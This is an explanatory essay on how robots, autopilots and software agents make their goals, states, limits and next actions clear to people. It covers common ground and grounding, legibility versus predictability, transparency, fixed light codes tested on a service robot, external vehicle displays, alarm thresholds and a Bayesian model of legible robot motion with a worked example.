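# How artificial agents make their goals and states clear to the people they work with

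## What must a person know about an agent in order to work with it?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it with some independence. Examples include a delivery robot, an aircraft's autopilot and a software assistant that books meetings. People who work with such an agent need to know what it is trying to do, what condition it is in and what it will do next. Psychologists, roboticists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied how an agent can make these things clear. Much of their vocabulary comes from research on how people make them clear to one another.

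People who know each other's work can coordinate with very few words. In a relay race, the runner with the baton comes up behind a teammate and calls "stick". In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) explain that this tells the teammate that the runner is close behind and reaching out the baton, and that the teammate should put their right hand back so the runner can place it in their palm. One word is enough because both runners have practised the handover, both know that it must happen within a short stretch of track, and each can count on the other knowing this.

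### Joint activity, common ground and grounding

Klein and colleagues built on the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark, whose book *Using Language* (1996) analyses how people coordinate in conversation. They extended his idea of a joint activity to teams and set two criteria for it. The parties must intend to work together, and what each of them does must depend on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end do not meet the second criterion, because they worked in parallel. The parties need no common goal beyond the wish to coordinate. Motorway drivers, for example, share almost no goal except to avoid a crash, yet they coordinate with strangers.

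Common ground makes this possible. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Two pianists need it to settle which Mozart duet they are about to play, and they have to keep updating it to stay in time. Clark distinguishes three parts. The first is initial common ground, which the partners bring with them: general knowledge, the conventions of the task, and what they know of each other's training and habits. A surgical team, for example, brings its own hospital's way of doing a given operation. The second is the history of public events during the work so far. Once a surgeon has cut tissue, some options are permanently gone, and a colleague who joins halfway through has to find that out. The third is the current state of the activity, which people can see by looking at the scene, as chess players do with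 the board. But Klein and colleagues warn that two people may look at the same thing, interpret it differently and each think that they agree.

Grounding is the process by which partners check, update and repair their shared understanding. In an example Clark and Brennan take from a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Alan's first sentence was a presentation, something offered for Barbara to consider. He had succeeded in asking his question only after an acceptance phase, in which she gave him evidence that she had understood. Before that, she might have failed to notice that he spoke, to catch his words or to understand what he meant.

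How much evidence of understanding people need depends on the task. Clark and Brennan's standard is understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A nod is enough for gossip but not for a telephone number, and in one study of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. People look for positive signs, such as an acknowledgement, a fitting reply or continued attention, and do not simply take silence for understanding. They also try to keep their combined effort low, and the medium affects how much effort each signal takes. On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" without interrupting, but on a keyboard link it is hard to time and may break into the other person's typing. The time and effort spent on signalling, monitoring, interpreting and repair is the coordination cost of joint work.

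Klein and colleagues describe what happens when the evidence is missing. One of them had given a talk in Scotland and arranged for a colleague to repeat it in Vienna. He asked an assistant to send the colleague "the presentation", and she sent the slides. He had also meant a separate file of exercises, which the session could not run without, and he discovered the mistake only the day before the flight. The colleague did not know he should have the exercises, so he did not ask for them, and his silence looked like confirmation that he had them. Klein and colleagues call this the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. They doubt that having the assistant report back what she had done would have helped much, since she had no reason to think anything was unclear. They think the speaker should have explained that he wanted the session in Vienna to be the same as the one in Scotland. The example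 gives partners a reason to make their goals known as well as their messages.

### The Basic Compact and the ten challenges

Klein and his co-authors name four requirements for joint activity: common ground, an agreement to work together, mutual predictability and mutual directability.

The Basic Compact is a usually tacit agreement that commits each party to give up some short-term aims for the sake of the joint work, to repair common ground when it fails, and to tell the others before dropping out. For example, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does, in his car. If the two have agreed on this directly, Alice slows down and avoids complicated short cuts. If a third person arranged it and Bob is unsure whether Alice accepted, he may see her turn down side streets, conclude that she is lost and drive off, while she circles back to look for him.

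For an agent to be predictable, its partner needs to know what it will do next and have a fair estimate of how long the action will take, how much skill it needs and how hard it will be. When both parties know the procedure, one can also infer from the other's inaction that there is no problem, because the other would have acted by now if there were. Directability is the ability of a partner to change what another is doing as conditions and priorities change. Without it, neither party can help the other out of trouble, even if they share a workspace.

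The same researchers turned these requirements into ten challenges for anyone who wants automation to work as a member of a team. On their list an agent must be able to

1. enter into a Basic Compact and do its part in maintaining common ground;
2. model its partners' intentions and how they are getting on;
3. act predictably, and predict what others will do;
4. take direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
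6. observe and interpret its partners' signals of status and intention;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. plan together with people, on the understanding that any plan is provisional;
9. help to direct attention to what matters without flooding people with messages;
10. help to keep coordination costs down.

The fifth challenge bears most directly on what a person must know. The agent must make six things obvious to those who supervise it or work with it: its targets, states, capacities, intentions, any changes in these, and its upcoming actions. Klein and colleagues argue that people need a model of the machine as a participant in the work, so they reject the common design advice that good automation goes unnoticed. They cite airline pilots whose flight computers left them wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

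People often build such a model of a human colleague by asking what they would think in the colleague's position and assuming that the colleague thinks something similar. Klein and colleagues observe that this shortcut is not usually available with a machine. Research on planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, helps to explain why. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) lists what an observer's picture of an agent may contain: its beliefs, its goals and intentions, its capabilities, what it is rewarded for, and how much computing the observer can do to work out a plan from all this. A mismatch on any of these can make the agent's behaviour hard to interpret. In one of the paper's illustrations, a robot takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit the wall on the direct route. The detour looks pointless to an observer who walks the direct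 route every day without thinking about the wall. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes interpretable behaviour in general as a set of strategies for handling this difference between what the person knows about the robot and the robot's actual model or plan.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) reports that psychologists have found that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently, and that they extend this expectation to robots. An observer can therefore often guess where a moving arm is going without knowing how its controller works. Chakraborti and colleagues think this expectation is reasonable for movement through space, where nearly everybody prefers the shorter path, but much less reliable for tasks with many steps, where people's expectations differ widely.

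Software that writes well is harder to judge. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that agents might one day join a team as a young child can, with a brittle, literal grasp of language. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, credit language models with making agents better at interpreting instructions and generating explanations, but hold that fluent interaction alone does not establish shared understanding. They imagine a user asking a personal assistant with access to their calendar and email to organise a busy week. The assistant may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. It has to infer some of the user's priorities from past behaviour, and a pleasant, well-written reply gives the user little evidence about whether it has inferred them correctly. Such prose probably encourages people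 to fall back on the assumption that whoever wrote it thinks as they do.

### Goal, intention, state and limit

The items in the fifth challenge are easy to confuse with one another. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, and a nurse finds it standing still in front of a closed door.

The robot's goal is the result it is working towards, here the delivery of a box of medicines to Ward 6. Its intention is the course of action it has chosen to reach that goal, such as going through this door and taking the service lift. The intention can change while the goal stays the same. If the lift is out of order, the robot may turn round and use the ramp to take the box to Ward 6. Its current state is its condition and situation now, including its position, its battery charge, whether the box is on board and whether its sensors have detected the nurse. A limit of ability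 is something it cannot do, or cannot do reliably, whatever its goal. This robot, for example, cannot open a door with a handle because it has no arm.

Each of the four could explain what the nurse sees, and each calls for a different response. If the goal was to deliver to the room behind this door, the robot has arrived and she should take the box. If it intends to let a bed through from the other side before going on, she should leave it alone. If a sensor has failed, she should call a technician. If the robot cannot open doors, she should open this one. She can't tell which response is right from a single amber light that means "stopped".

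People also mix up these categories when they talk to each other. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which the experimenters introduced a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make the wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the aircraft was losing fuel. The aircraft was handling badly, but the first officer was managing to keep it level by working hard. He had answered truthfully about his own ability to cope, and the captain took his answer as a report on the state of the aircraft.

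A further difficulty with machines is that an agent can disclose only the limits that its designers or its own monitoring have identified. Klein and colleagues say that agents may be a "formula for disaster" if they cannot recognize the limits of their competence, are complex and opaque, and are hard to direct.

### Legibility, predictability, transparency and directability

The robot is now moving down a wide corridor that forks at the end, with Ward 5 to the left and Ward 6 to the right. A porter walking towards it wants to know which way it will turn.

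Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's goal or state from its actions or signals. Dragan and Srinivasa, who work on robot arms, define legible motion as motion that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". If the hospital robot moves to the right-hand side well before the fork, the porter can tell early that it is going to Ward 6. The porter could also learn this from a lit arrow on the robot.

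Predictability is how closely the agent's actions match what an observer who already knows the goal expects. The pharmacist who loaded the box knows that it is going to Ward 6, so she expects the robot to go straight down the middle of the corridor and turn at the fork. If it does, it is predictable to her, but for most of the corridor the porter learns nothing about where it is going. Legibility depends on inferring the goal from the action, as the porter must, while predictability depends on inferring the action from the goal, as the pharmacist does. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined this difference mathematically and found in experiments that the two properties can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legibility to the handwriting people produce with some effort for a reader, and predictability to the usual scrawl a friend would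 expect to find in their diary.

The literature uses "predictability" in more than one sense. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines it as an observer's ability to predict how a behaviour will be completed, given its beginning. Chakraborti and colleagues use it in much the same way, and call a match with the observer's expectations "explicability". The difference between explicability and predictability matters when there are several equally good routes. If two corridors of the same length lead to Ward 6, the pharmacist would find either one unsurprising, but she cannot say which the robot will take until it has entered one of them. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that an agent may do exactly what an observer expects while pursuing a different goal from the one the observer has in mind. A visitor who thinks the robot is going to a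 charging point next to Ward 6 will predict its route correctly, and will be puzzled only when it stops at the nurses' desk.

Transparency is how much an agent discloses about its state, its reasons and its expected next actions. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* sets out a widely used model, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, which sorts this information into three levels: the agent's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes. A screen on the hospital robot might show that it is going to Ward 6 by the ramp, that it chose the ramp because the lift is out of order, and that it expects to arrive four minutes late. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) proposed the model as a basis for designing interfaces and discussed how transparency would affect operators' trust and workload.

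"Transparency" is also used in different ways. Chakraborti and colleagues note that some planning research uses it for what others call legibility. DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, defines it as the operator's awareness of an agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention, which makes it a state of the operator's mind. It is better to keep disclosure separate from awareness, because disclosing information does not guarantee that the person notices it. The robot's screen may show everything about the late delivery while the nurse is looking at a patient. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the robot has then made a presentation that the nurse has not accepted.

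A robot can be legible, predictable and transparent and still carry on with the wrong job, so it also needs directability, which means that people can redirect it. If a patient on Ward 5 needs the medicine first, the nurse has to be able to send the robot there. People can give some direction beforehand through what Klein and colleagues call policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change without rewriting its code. The hospital might bar the robot from the corridor outside the operating theatres until six in the evening. Because the rule is enforced from outside the agent, it still applies when the robot's own software is faulty, and staff who know the rule can predict at least that much of the robot's behaviour.

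### Meanings fixed in advance and meanings formed in use

The lit arrow and the early drift to the right are useful only if the people in the corridor understand them as intended. A regular pairing of a signal or an action with a meaning is a convention, and it works because the partners expect each other to follow it. Klein and colleagues use "convention" only for pairings that come from outside the current task, such as traffic rules or professional norms. They use "precedent" for meanings a team settles during the work, as when surgeons establish during an operation what counts as an adequately sealed vessel.

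*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that common ground takes effort to build and further effort each time it is used. Scuba divers agree on a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, because ambiguity would be dangerous. American Sign Language takes far longer to learn and is as ambiguous and open-ended as speech, but its users can discuss anything in it.

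Designers of artificial agents face a similar choice. They can give an agent hardcoded common ground, meanings that they fix before use and the agent cannot revise during the work. For example, a blue light on the hospital robot means that it is waiting for a person, on every ward and for every visitor. Or they can build an agent that forms conventions with the people around it, so that after some weeks on Ward 6, a pause beside the nurses' desk means that the box contains something for them to sign for.

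## What can fixed signals tell people, and when do they fail?

A fixed code is the simplest form of hardcoded common ground. Designers list the states that people may need to know about, give each one a signal and build the pairs into the machine. The hospital robot might show green when it is moving, blue when it is waiting for a person, amber when it is stopped and red when it has a fault. The software must detect which state the robot is in and switch on the right light. Nothing that happens on the ward changes the pairs, so the robot will still use blue for waiting even if a nurse has misread it every day for a month.

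A hospital can teach people what blue means on a robot, or the designers can choose a signal people already know, such as red for trouble. Teaching works for staff, but nobody can train every visitor, so a robot that meets strangers depends on associations they already have. People form those associations in other settings, and a signal that is clear on a car or a kettle may not be clear on a robot.

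Scuba divers cannot talk under water, so they learn a small set of hand signs in training. Some of the signs would mislead an untrained person. A raised thumb, which on land usually means that all is well, tells a diver to go up. A diver who is fine makes a ring with thumb and forefinger, and the partner returns the ring to confirm receiving the message. A small set like this suits urgent messages because people can remember a few signs even when they are frightened, and designers can make a few signs look very different from one another. Each sign has one meaning, so the partner can read it without knowing the situation or working out what the other diver had in mind. Divers do most of the coordinating in advance, during training, but most of what they might want to tell each other has to wait until they are back on the boat.

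Road users also manage with a small code. As Klein and colleagues observe, drivers who have never met have no earlier agreements to rely on. They use brake lights and indicators, and a driver who sees trouble ahead may pump the brakes early to warn the car behind. A driver rushing somebody to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to tell others that the car will be less predictable than usual and that some of the ordinary rules are suspended. Designers cannot foresee every state a robot will get into, but they can reserve a signal for the states they did not anticipate.

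Robots have no standard set of signals like the one in the highway code. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, point out that current industrial standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 for driverless industrial vehicles, offer little guidance on how to convey essential information in signals that people can read. Two manufacturers may therefore follow the same standard but use the same colour for different things.

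### Coloured lights against speech, gaze and gesture

Schreiter's team tested how much of such a code members of the public understand without being taught it. They used a wheeled service robot with a built-in LED strip and, for comparison, mounted a NAO on top of the same base. The NAO is a small humanoid robot that can talk, turn its head and point. The team wrote five messages, each with one version for the lights and one for the humanoid.

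| Message | Light strip | Humanoid on top |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Green pulse | Sits still |
| Request for attention | White pulse, twice a second | Waves and asks for assistance |
| Left turn | Yellow light sweeping along the strip, over green | Turns its head left, points left and announces the turn |
| Error | Red pulse, once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and announces an error |
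| Obstacle | Red pulse, once a second | Looks and points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it |

A hundred people watched clips of 5 to 20 seconds online, in random order, and could replay them. After each clip they chose one of six answers about what the robot had communicated and rated how hard the message was to understand. The researchers dropped three people who had failed both attention checks and analysed the other 97. They then repeated the study with 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich, who watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30 and answered on their phones or on paper. An experimenter drove the robot and triggered every signal with a hand-held controller, so sensor errors could not make it show the wrong light, as they sometimes will on a ward.

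The humanoid did better on all three messages for which the researchers had predicted it would. In the online and museum answers combined, people recognised its request for attention 85 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for the white pulse. The rates were 77 and 33 per cent for the turn, and 91 and 77 per cent for the error. The gap for the error was much smaller than the other two, but the paper's statistical test still found a clear difference, even though its conclusion calls the lights "equally effective" for simple states such as errors.

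Schreiter and colleagues credit the red light's success to conventions that people learn early in life from traffic signals and household electronics. The yellow sweep, which imitated a car's indicator, did badly, and they suggest that it lost clarity outside traffic. That seems right, but the sweep's design may also have made it harder to understand. A car's indicator shows the direction by its position on one side of the car, whereas people had to work out the robot's direction from the way a light moved along a strip. The paper describes the sweep for a left turn as running from left to right. A person facing the robot has left and right the other way round, and would have to guess whose left and right applied. The questionnaire could not reveal such mistakes, because the answer it offered was that the robot "announced to turn", with no mention of the side, which a porter would need to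 know to step out of the robot's way.

The signals for "error" and "obstacle" were nearly the same red pulse. In both versions of the obstacle message, the robot stopped in front of the obstruction and turned 45 degrees to make the signal easier to see, but people could not tell from the light whether the robot was broken or blocked. A bystander should call a technician if the robot is broken, but move the obstruction if it is blocked. The questionnaire had no answer for a blocked path either, and the researchers counted "communicated that an error occurred" as correct. By that measure the lights did best, with 77 per cent of people choosing "error" for the red pulse, compared with 54 per cent for the humanoid with speech and 28 per cent for the humanoid without it.

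These three figures are a poor guide to which signal was clearer. The humanoid had told people aloud that the way was blocked and that it could not move until they cleared it, but someone who understood this could still reasonably have ticked "tried to get attention". People also rated the red pulse the easiest of the three to understand, at 3.98 on a scale where 5 is extremely easy, against 3.49 for the humanoid with speech, so a signal can evidently feel clear without telling people what they need to know to help.

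The study compared two fixed codes. The designers scripted both as hardcoded common ground, and even the humanoid could not rephrase its sentences for a visitor who looked puzzled. The lights used a largely arbitrary code, while the visitors had been learning speech and pointing since infancy. The result therefore shows how much a familiar code helps when nobody has had any instruction. It does not show how well the lights would work after five minutes of teaching, or after a week of working beside the robot. Schreiter and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared two whole packages, so the study cannot separate the contributions of speech, gaze and pointing.

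The average share of correct answers across all messages fell from 0.65 among people who watched the robot on video online to 0.35 among people who saw the real robot in the museum. The setting accounted for more of the variation between scores than the choice of lights or humanoid did. Scores for the lights fell the most, except for the green idle pulse, which people read about as well in both places. Schreiter and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, distraction and awkward viewing angles. Some of it may have come from the procedure, since different people took part in the two settings and only the online group had a replay button.

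In other ways the museum was an easier setting than a hospital would be. Screens kept other visitors at a distance, and a sound marked the start and end of every message. Klein and colleagues use Clark's joint action ladder, which has four rungs: a person attends to a signal, perceives its content, understands it and acts on it. They regard it as fairly safe to infer the lower rungs from the higher, since somebody who acts on a message has probably read it, but inferring the higher from the lower is risky. The museum visitors knew when to look, so the experiment mostly measured understanding. A nurse with a patient to watch may never attend to the signal, and rates in a busy corridor could well be lower than 0.35.

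### Displays on the outside of automated vehicles

Addressing strangers is hardest on the street. A driverless car cannot nod or wave a pedestrian across as a driver can, so engineers have designed external human-machine interfaces, lights, symbols or text that show people outside an automated vehicle what it is doing. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) describes Dey's taxonomy of these displays. It covers the states a vehicle may display, such as yielding, driving, starting to move or standing still, and whether the message is for one person, several particular people or everyone in view. It also covers where the message appears, which may be on the vehicle, street equipment, the road surface or a person's own device.

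A car's signal can be seen by people it is not meant for, a problem the museum robot did not have. Suppose a car stops for a woman at the kerb and lights a sign on its front to show that it is yielding. A boy on the far pavement sees the same sign. The car is yielding, but traffic in the lane nearer to him has not stopped, and he cannot tell from the sign that it was meant for her. Colour can also mislead. Green on the front of a car might mean that the car is going, as green on the robot meant normal operation, or that the pedestrian may go, as it does at a crossing. Text would make the meaning clear to people who can read the language, but not to small children and many tourists. If each manufacturer also chose its own code, pedestrians would have to recognise a car's make before they could read its lights.

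The pedestrian can also watch how the car moves, which usually matches the display. When the display shows "yielding" but the car keeps its speed, the speed is the better guide because it is what could hurt her. But after seeing the display be right a hundred times, she may stop checking. Designers could reduce this risk by wiring the display to the brakes, so that it lights only when the car is slowing. It would then light later than a display based on the car's plans, leaving her less time to use it, and by then she could perhaps see the car slowing anyway.

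Li and colleagues say current methods of signalling intent are often rigid and specific to one kind of agent. They think it is unclear whether the large body of research on vehicle displays will apply to humanoid or household robots. What happened with the yellow sweep in Munich gives some support to that doubt. They also note that every channel has a weakness. Lights can show a location precisely but are easy to miss in a cluttered scene. Sound works despite visual clutter, but loud machinery can drown it out. Vibration reaches a person reliably but can convey little. A signal that works on a quiet test track may need a different channel on a building site.

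### A runway change that deleted the altitude limits

Unlike untaught museum visitors, airline pilots train for years on their displays, so when a fixed code fails them, unfamiliar colours are unlikely to be the reason. Klein and colleagues describe a case from a simulator study that Sarter and Woods published in 2000.

As a pilot prepares to descend, the air traffic controller clears the aircraft to land on runway 24 Left and sets altitude limits for several points on the way down. The pilot enters all of this into the flight computer. Soon afterwards, an equipment failure forces the controller to change the runway to 24 Right. The pilot enters the new runway, the system acknowledges it, and the automation starts flying towards the new target. The altitude limits still apply because the controller has not withdrawn them, but the designers programmed the software to delete the earlier entries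 whenever a pilot enters a new approach. The only sign of the deletion is that two indications disappear from the display. Unless the pilot steps in, the aircraft will descend through the limits.

Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or never understood what the automation had done, 12 noticed at some point but could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits, and only 2 caught the problem in time. Expertise gave these pilots little protection. This was a small sample in one simulated scenario on the cockpit equipment of the day, so we cannot infer how often this happens in airline service. Outside the simulator, pilots similarly complain that flight management systems, which seldom malfunction, occasionally seem to drop a waypoint, cancel an altitude restriction or change mode on their own.

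The simulator software followed its rule exactly, so nothing was broken in this case either. A human co-pilot would have kept to the limits, because both people would have known that a change of runway didn't affect those limits. Klein and colleagues treat this as an example of the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, the same pattern that nearly sent the slides to Vienna without the exercises. The pilot believed that the computer still had the limits, but it didn't, and it had no procedure for asking about them. The pilot took the lack of a query as a sign that all was well.

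The acknowledgement of the new runway probably strengthened that belief, because it was accurate about the runway and looked like an answer to the whole instruction. The missing indications were much weaker evidence. A light that comes on can catch the eye, but a pilot notices a missing one only by remembering that it was there, and this pilot would have had to do so while busy re-entering an approach.

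Most of the pilots who noticed were still too late. After noticing, a pilot has to work out what has gone, recall or look up the figures, and then re-enter them or take over by hand, all in an aircraft that is already descending. The useful test is whether pilots find out early enough to respond. This system would pass if a designer checked only whether the information was on the display.

Immanuel Barshi, who writes on automation surprises, distinguishes a person "in the loop", who directly controls a machine, from one "on the loop", who supervises it. Because the supervisor must be ready to intervene, Barshi argues, the system must clearly indicate its transitions as well as its states and any potential problems. The simulator cockpit showed the current state accurately, since the indications disappeared along with the limits, but it gave no separate signal when the limits were deleted.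 Klein and colleagues cite related work by Olson and Sarter, who found that flight management systems can hide the later effects of a choice, so a pilot makes it without seeing what it will do further along the route. A good colleague would mention those effects when the pilot makes the choice.

A fixed message could have done that here. When the pilot entered the new runway, the screen might have shown a warning that the change would delete four altitude limits, with an option to keep them. A designer would only have had to foresee, years earlier, that a controller might change the runway and leave the limits in force, which was not hard to foresee. But a set of fixed signals that covers a whole flight requires thousands of such guesses, and pilots run into the situations that designers missed.

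### Why alarms go off too early or too late

Trouble that builds up slowly is harder to put into a code, because there is no single moment to announce. Suppose ice forms on one wing, or an engine gradually loses power. The autopilot corrects harder as the imbalance grows, so the crew see an aircraft flying straight and level. Klein and colleagues explain that nothing shows the crew how hard the automation is working until it nears the limit of its ability or authority. The crew may then take over too late or unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch off its path before they get it under control. Researchers call this a bumpy transfer of control, and it has contributed to several incidents and accidents.

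In a well-coordinated human crew, the person flying would say that the aircraft was getting harder to control. Klein and colleagues want automation to signal in a similar way when it is having trouble and when it is approaching the limits of what it can handle. The standard solution is an alarm that goes off when some quantity crosses a threshold. They regard this as a dilemma because the alarm will inevitably go off too early or too late.

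A made-up example shows why. Suppose the autopilot's effort runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is all the correction it can apply. Ice raises the effort from 10 by four points a minute, so the autopilot will reach its limit after about 22 minutes. Ordinary turbulence raises the effort to 50 for only a few seconds. An alarm set at 40 would give the crew 15 minutes to deal with the ice, but it would also sound in every patch of rough air. An alarm set at 85 would not sound in turbulence, but it would leave the crew less than four minutes to deal with the ice. A reading of 50 is harmless in turbulence but an early warning in ice, and an alarm with a fixed threshold responds only to the reading.

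Designers can refine the rule, for instance by having the alarm wait until the effort has stayed above 40 for two minutes. This would filter out the bumps and delay the warning by only two minutes, but half an hour of steady rough air could still set off the alarm. "Inevitably" is also too strong for conditions that are simply on or off, such as an open cargo door. For anything that comes in degrees, though, each refinement is another fixed rule that designers have to get right beforehand.

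People tend to remove alarms that go off too early. Klein and colleagues report that designers have added warnings that sound whenever the automation is active, but practitioners usually remove them because they find them a nuisance or a distraction, which leaves the crew without a warning, as before.

A single reading may need a lot of context to interpret. During an operation on a blood vessel in the brain, the patient's heart slowed. The junior of two anaesthesiologists treated this, and the heart then beat too fast. His senior came back into the room, glanced at the monitors and commented on the fast heartbeat. The junior answered that it was better than a slow one. That was true in this operation, and the senior could also gather from the reply that the heart had been slow and that his colleague had treated it. A fixed heart-rate threshold would give the same result whether the patient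 was recovering from a slow heart rate or developing a new problem.

The right time for a signal also depends on what the listener is doing. At the Johnson Space Center, mission controllers who wanted to speak to a colleague on another subsystem first listened in on that colleague's voice channel, and waited if the colleague was dealing with something more important. Interruptions can be dangerous. Pilots have missed critical checklist steps after air traffic controllers interrupted them to ask for information, and this contributed to a number of accidents. A fixed alarm sounds when the quantity it monitors crosses a set threshold, whatever the pilot is doing.

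To get around the threshold, Sarter and her colleagues signalled the automation's activity through touch, with cues that pilots could feel without interrupting other work. Klein and colleagues call the approach successful. Pilots could stay aware of changes at the edge of their attention and look into only those that seemed odd in the circumstances. The code is still fixed, but the pilot now judges which changes are alarming, using knowledge of the weather and the flight that the designers could not have had. The cues constantly take up some attention, and they work only for people who know what normal feels like.

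### Four kinds of failure

These cases involve four kinds of failure. Telling them apart matters because a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

A fixed signal fails most simply when the person has never learned what it means. In the Munich study, for example, most people did not take the white pulse for a request. A person may not even realise that a signal is more than decoration. Designers can test for this by asking newcomers what a light means, giving them a short lesson and asking again. If the answers improve, the designers can teach the code or borrow a more familiar one.

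Teaching people what a signal means does not help if the signal is ambiguous. The nurse who finds the hospital robot standing at a door knows what its amber light means but still can't tell which of four responses is right. The red pulse that was used for both a fault and an obstacle is ambiguous in the same way. One cause is that designers try to put different kinds of information into one signal. Li and colleagues separate immediate actions, short-term plans and long-term goals, and advise against mixing them in a single signal. Splitting the amber light into four signals would remove the ambiguity, but every new nurse would have three more signals to learn.

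A message is missing when the designers never listed the state it would report. The autopilot that strained against the ice had no signal for strain. In such cases the machine usually shows its default signal, which tends to look like "normal". If the hospital robot has no signal for being lost, it may drive round the basement with its green light on. A general signal for trouble outside the list, like a car's hazard lights, would help when the software can detect that something is wrong. When it can't, the people nearby have to notice the problem themselves.

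People can miss an unannounced change even when the code has a good signal for both the state before and the state after. The deleted altitude limits are the clearest case. The meanings of the signals can also change. Hardcoded meanings stay the same while people work, but the manufacturer may revise them between shifts. If a software update makes blue mean "charging" instead of "waiting for a person", the nurses who learned the old code best will be the most likely to misread the robot, and they will have no reason to ask what blue means.

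## How can an agent's actions reveal its goal?

People can interpret a robot arm's movements even if it has no lights or voice. The arm has to move anyway to do its job, so designers can try to choose a movement that helps people work out its goal early. People don't have to learn a colour code to follow it, but they do need some idea of how the arm would normally move.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa based their 2013 account of legibility and predictability on two inferences from the psychologists Csibra and Gergely. Someone who sees a friend pouring beans into a grinder can infer that the friend wants coffee, as the porter infers the robot's ward from its drift to the right. The second inference goes from goal to action, so someone who already knows that the friend wants coffee can expect the beans to go into the grinder, as the pharmacist expects the robot to take the usual route.

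### Why a direct reach can be unclear

Suppose two bottles stand close together on a table and a robot arm has to pick up the one on the right. A person who knows the goal will expect a straight reach, but someone who doesn't will learn little from it, because the straight paths to the two bottles are close together for much of the way. If the hand swings out to the right first, the person who doesn't know the goal can rule out the left-hand bottle early, but the person who does may wonder about the detour.

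If the bottles were at opposite ends of the table, reaching in a straight line would satisfy both people. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that roboticists had tended to assume expected motion automatically makes a robot's intentions clear. That is true only while a single goal explains what the observer has seen, and on a crowded table several goals often do.

### How efficiency makes one goal more probable than another

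To pick a legible movement, the robot's software needs an estimate of what an observer will conclude from it. The 2013 model builds this estimate on people's expectation that others will reach their goals efficiently. It uses these symbols:

- S is the position where the hand starts, and Q is the position it has reached.
- G is any goal that the observer considers possible, and G* is the robot's actual goal.
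- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a whole path, ξ(t) is the position on it at time t, and ξ(S→Q) is the part the observer has seen so far.
- C is the cost of a path or part of a path, by whatever standard of efficiency the observer applies.
- V(Q, G) is the lowest cost at which the robot could get from Q to G.
- P(G) is the probability that the observer gave to G before the robot moved.
- Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.
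- T is the duration of the movement, and f(t) is the weight that the legibility score gives to time t.

In their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa used a cost function equal to half the squared speed, added up along the path. This cost function favours smooth movements straight to the goal.

The score for predictability is the simpler of the two:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

Here exp(−C) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power −C. The lowest-cost path gets the highest score, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.72. This kind of observer is only a little surprised by a slight detour but very surprised by a long one.

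The inference from action to goal uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The observer asks how probable the path so far would be if the robot were heading for G. Strictly, the answer requires adding up every way in which the robot could carry on from Q to G. Dragan and Srinivasa replace that sum with the cheapest way of carrying on, which gives

P(G | ξ(S→Q)) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(ξ(S→Q)) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

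The numerator of the fraction contains the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far, and the denominator contains the cost of reaching G by the best route from the start. Their ratio depends on how large a detour the robot would have made if G were its goal, so the smaller the detour, the more probable G is.

In the example with the bottles, suppose both are equally likely to be the goal at first, and the best route to each has a cost of 10. The arm can start directly toward its goal or swing out to the right.

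| | Direct start | Exaggerated start |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the path so far | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the right-hand bottle, the true goal | 6 | 6.5 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the left-hand bottle | 6.5 | 8 |
| Detour if the goal is the right-hand bottle | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detour if the goal is the left-hand bottle | 0.5 | 2 |
| Probability of the right-hand bottle | 0.62 | 0.82 |

After the direct start, the right-hand bottle gets exp(0) = 1 and the left-hand bottle exp(−0.5) = 0.607, so the probability of the true goal is 1/1.607, or 0.62. After the exaggerated start, the figures are 0.607 and 0.135, and the probability rises to 0.607/0.742, or 0.82. The whole reach now costs 10.5 instead of 10. The observer's belief depends on the difference between the two detours, and the exaggerated start adds 0.5 to the detour for the true goal but 1.5 to the detour for the other bottle.

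The answer also depends on the scale of the costs, which represents how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If every cost in the table were twice as large, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.95. Designers cannot find this scale by examining the robot, because the scale describes the observer.

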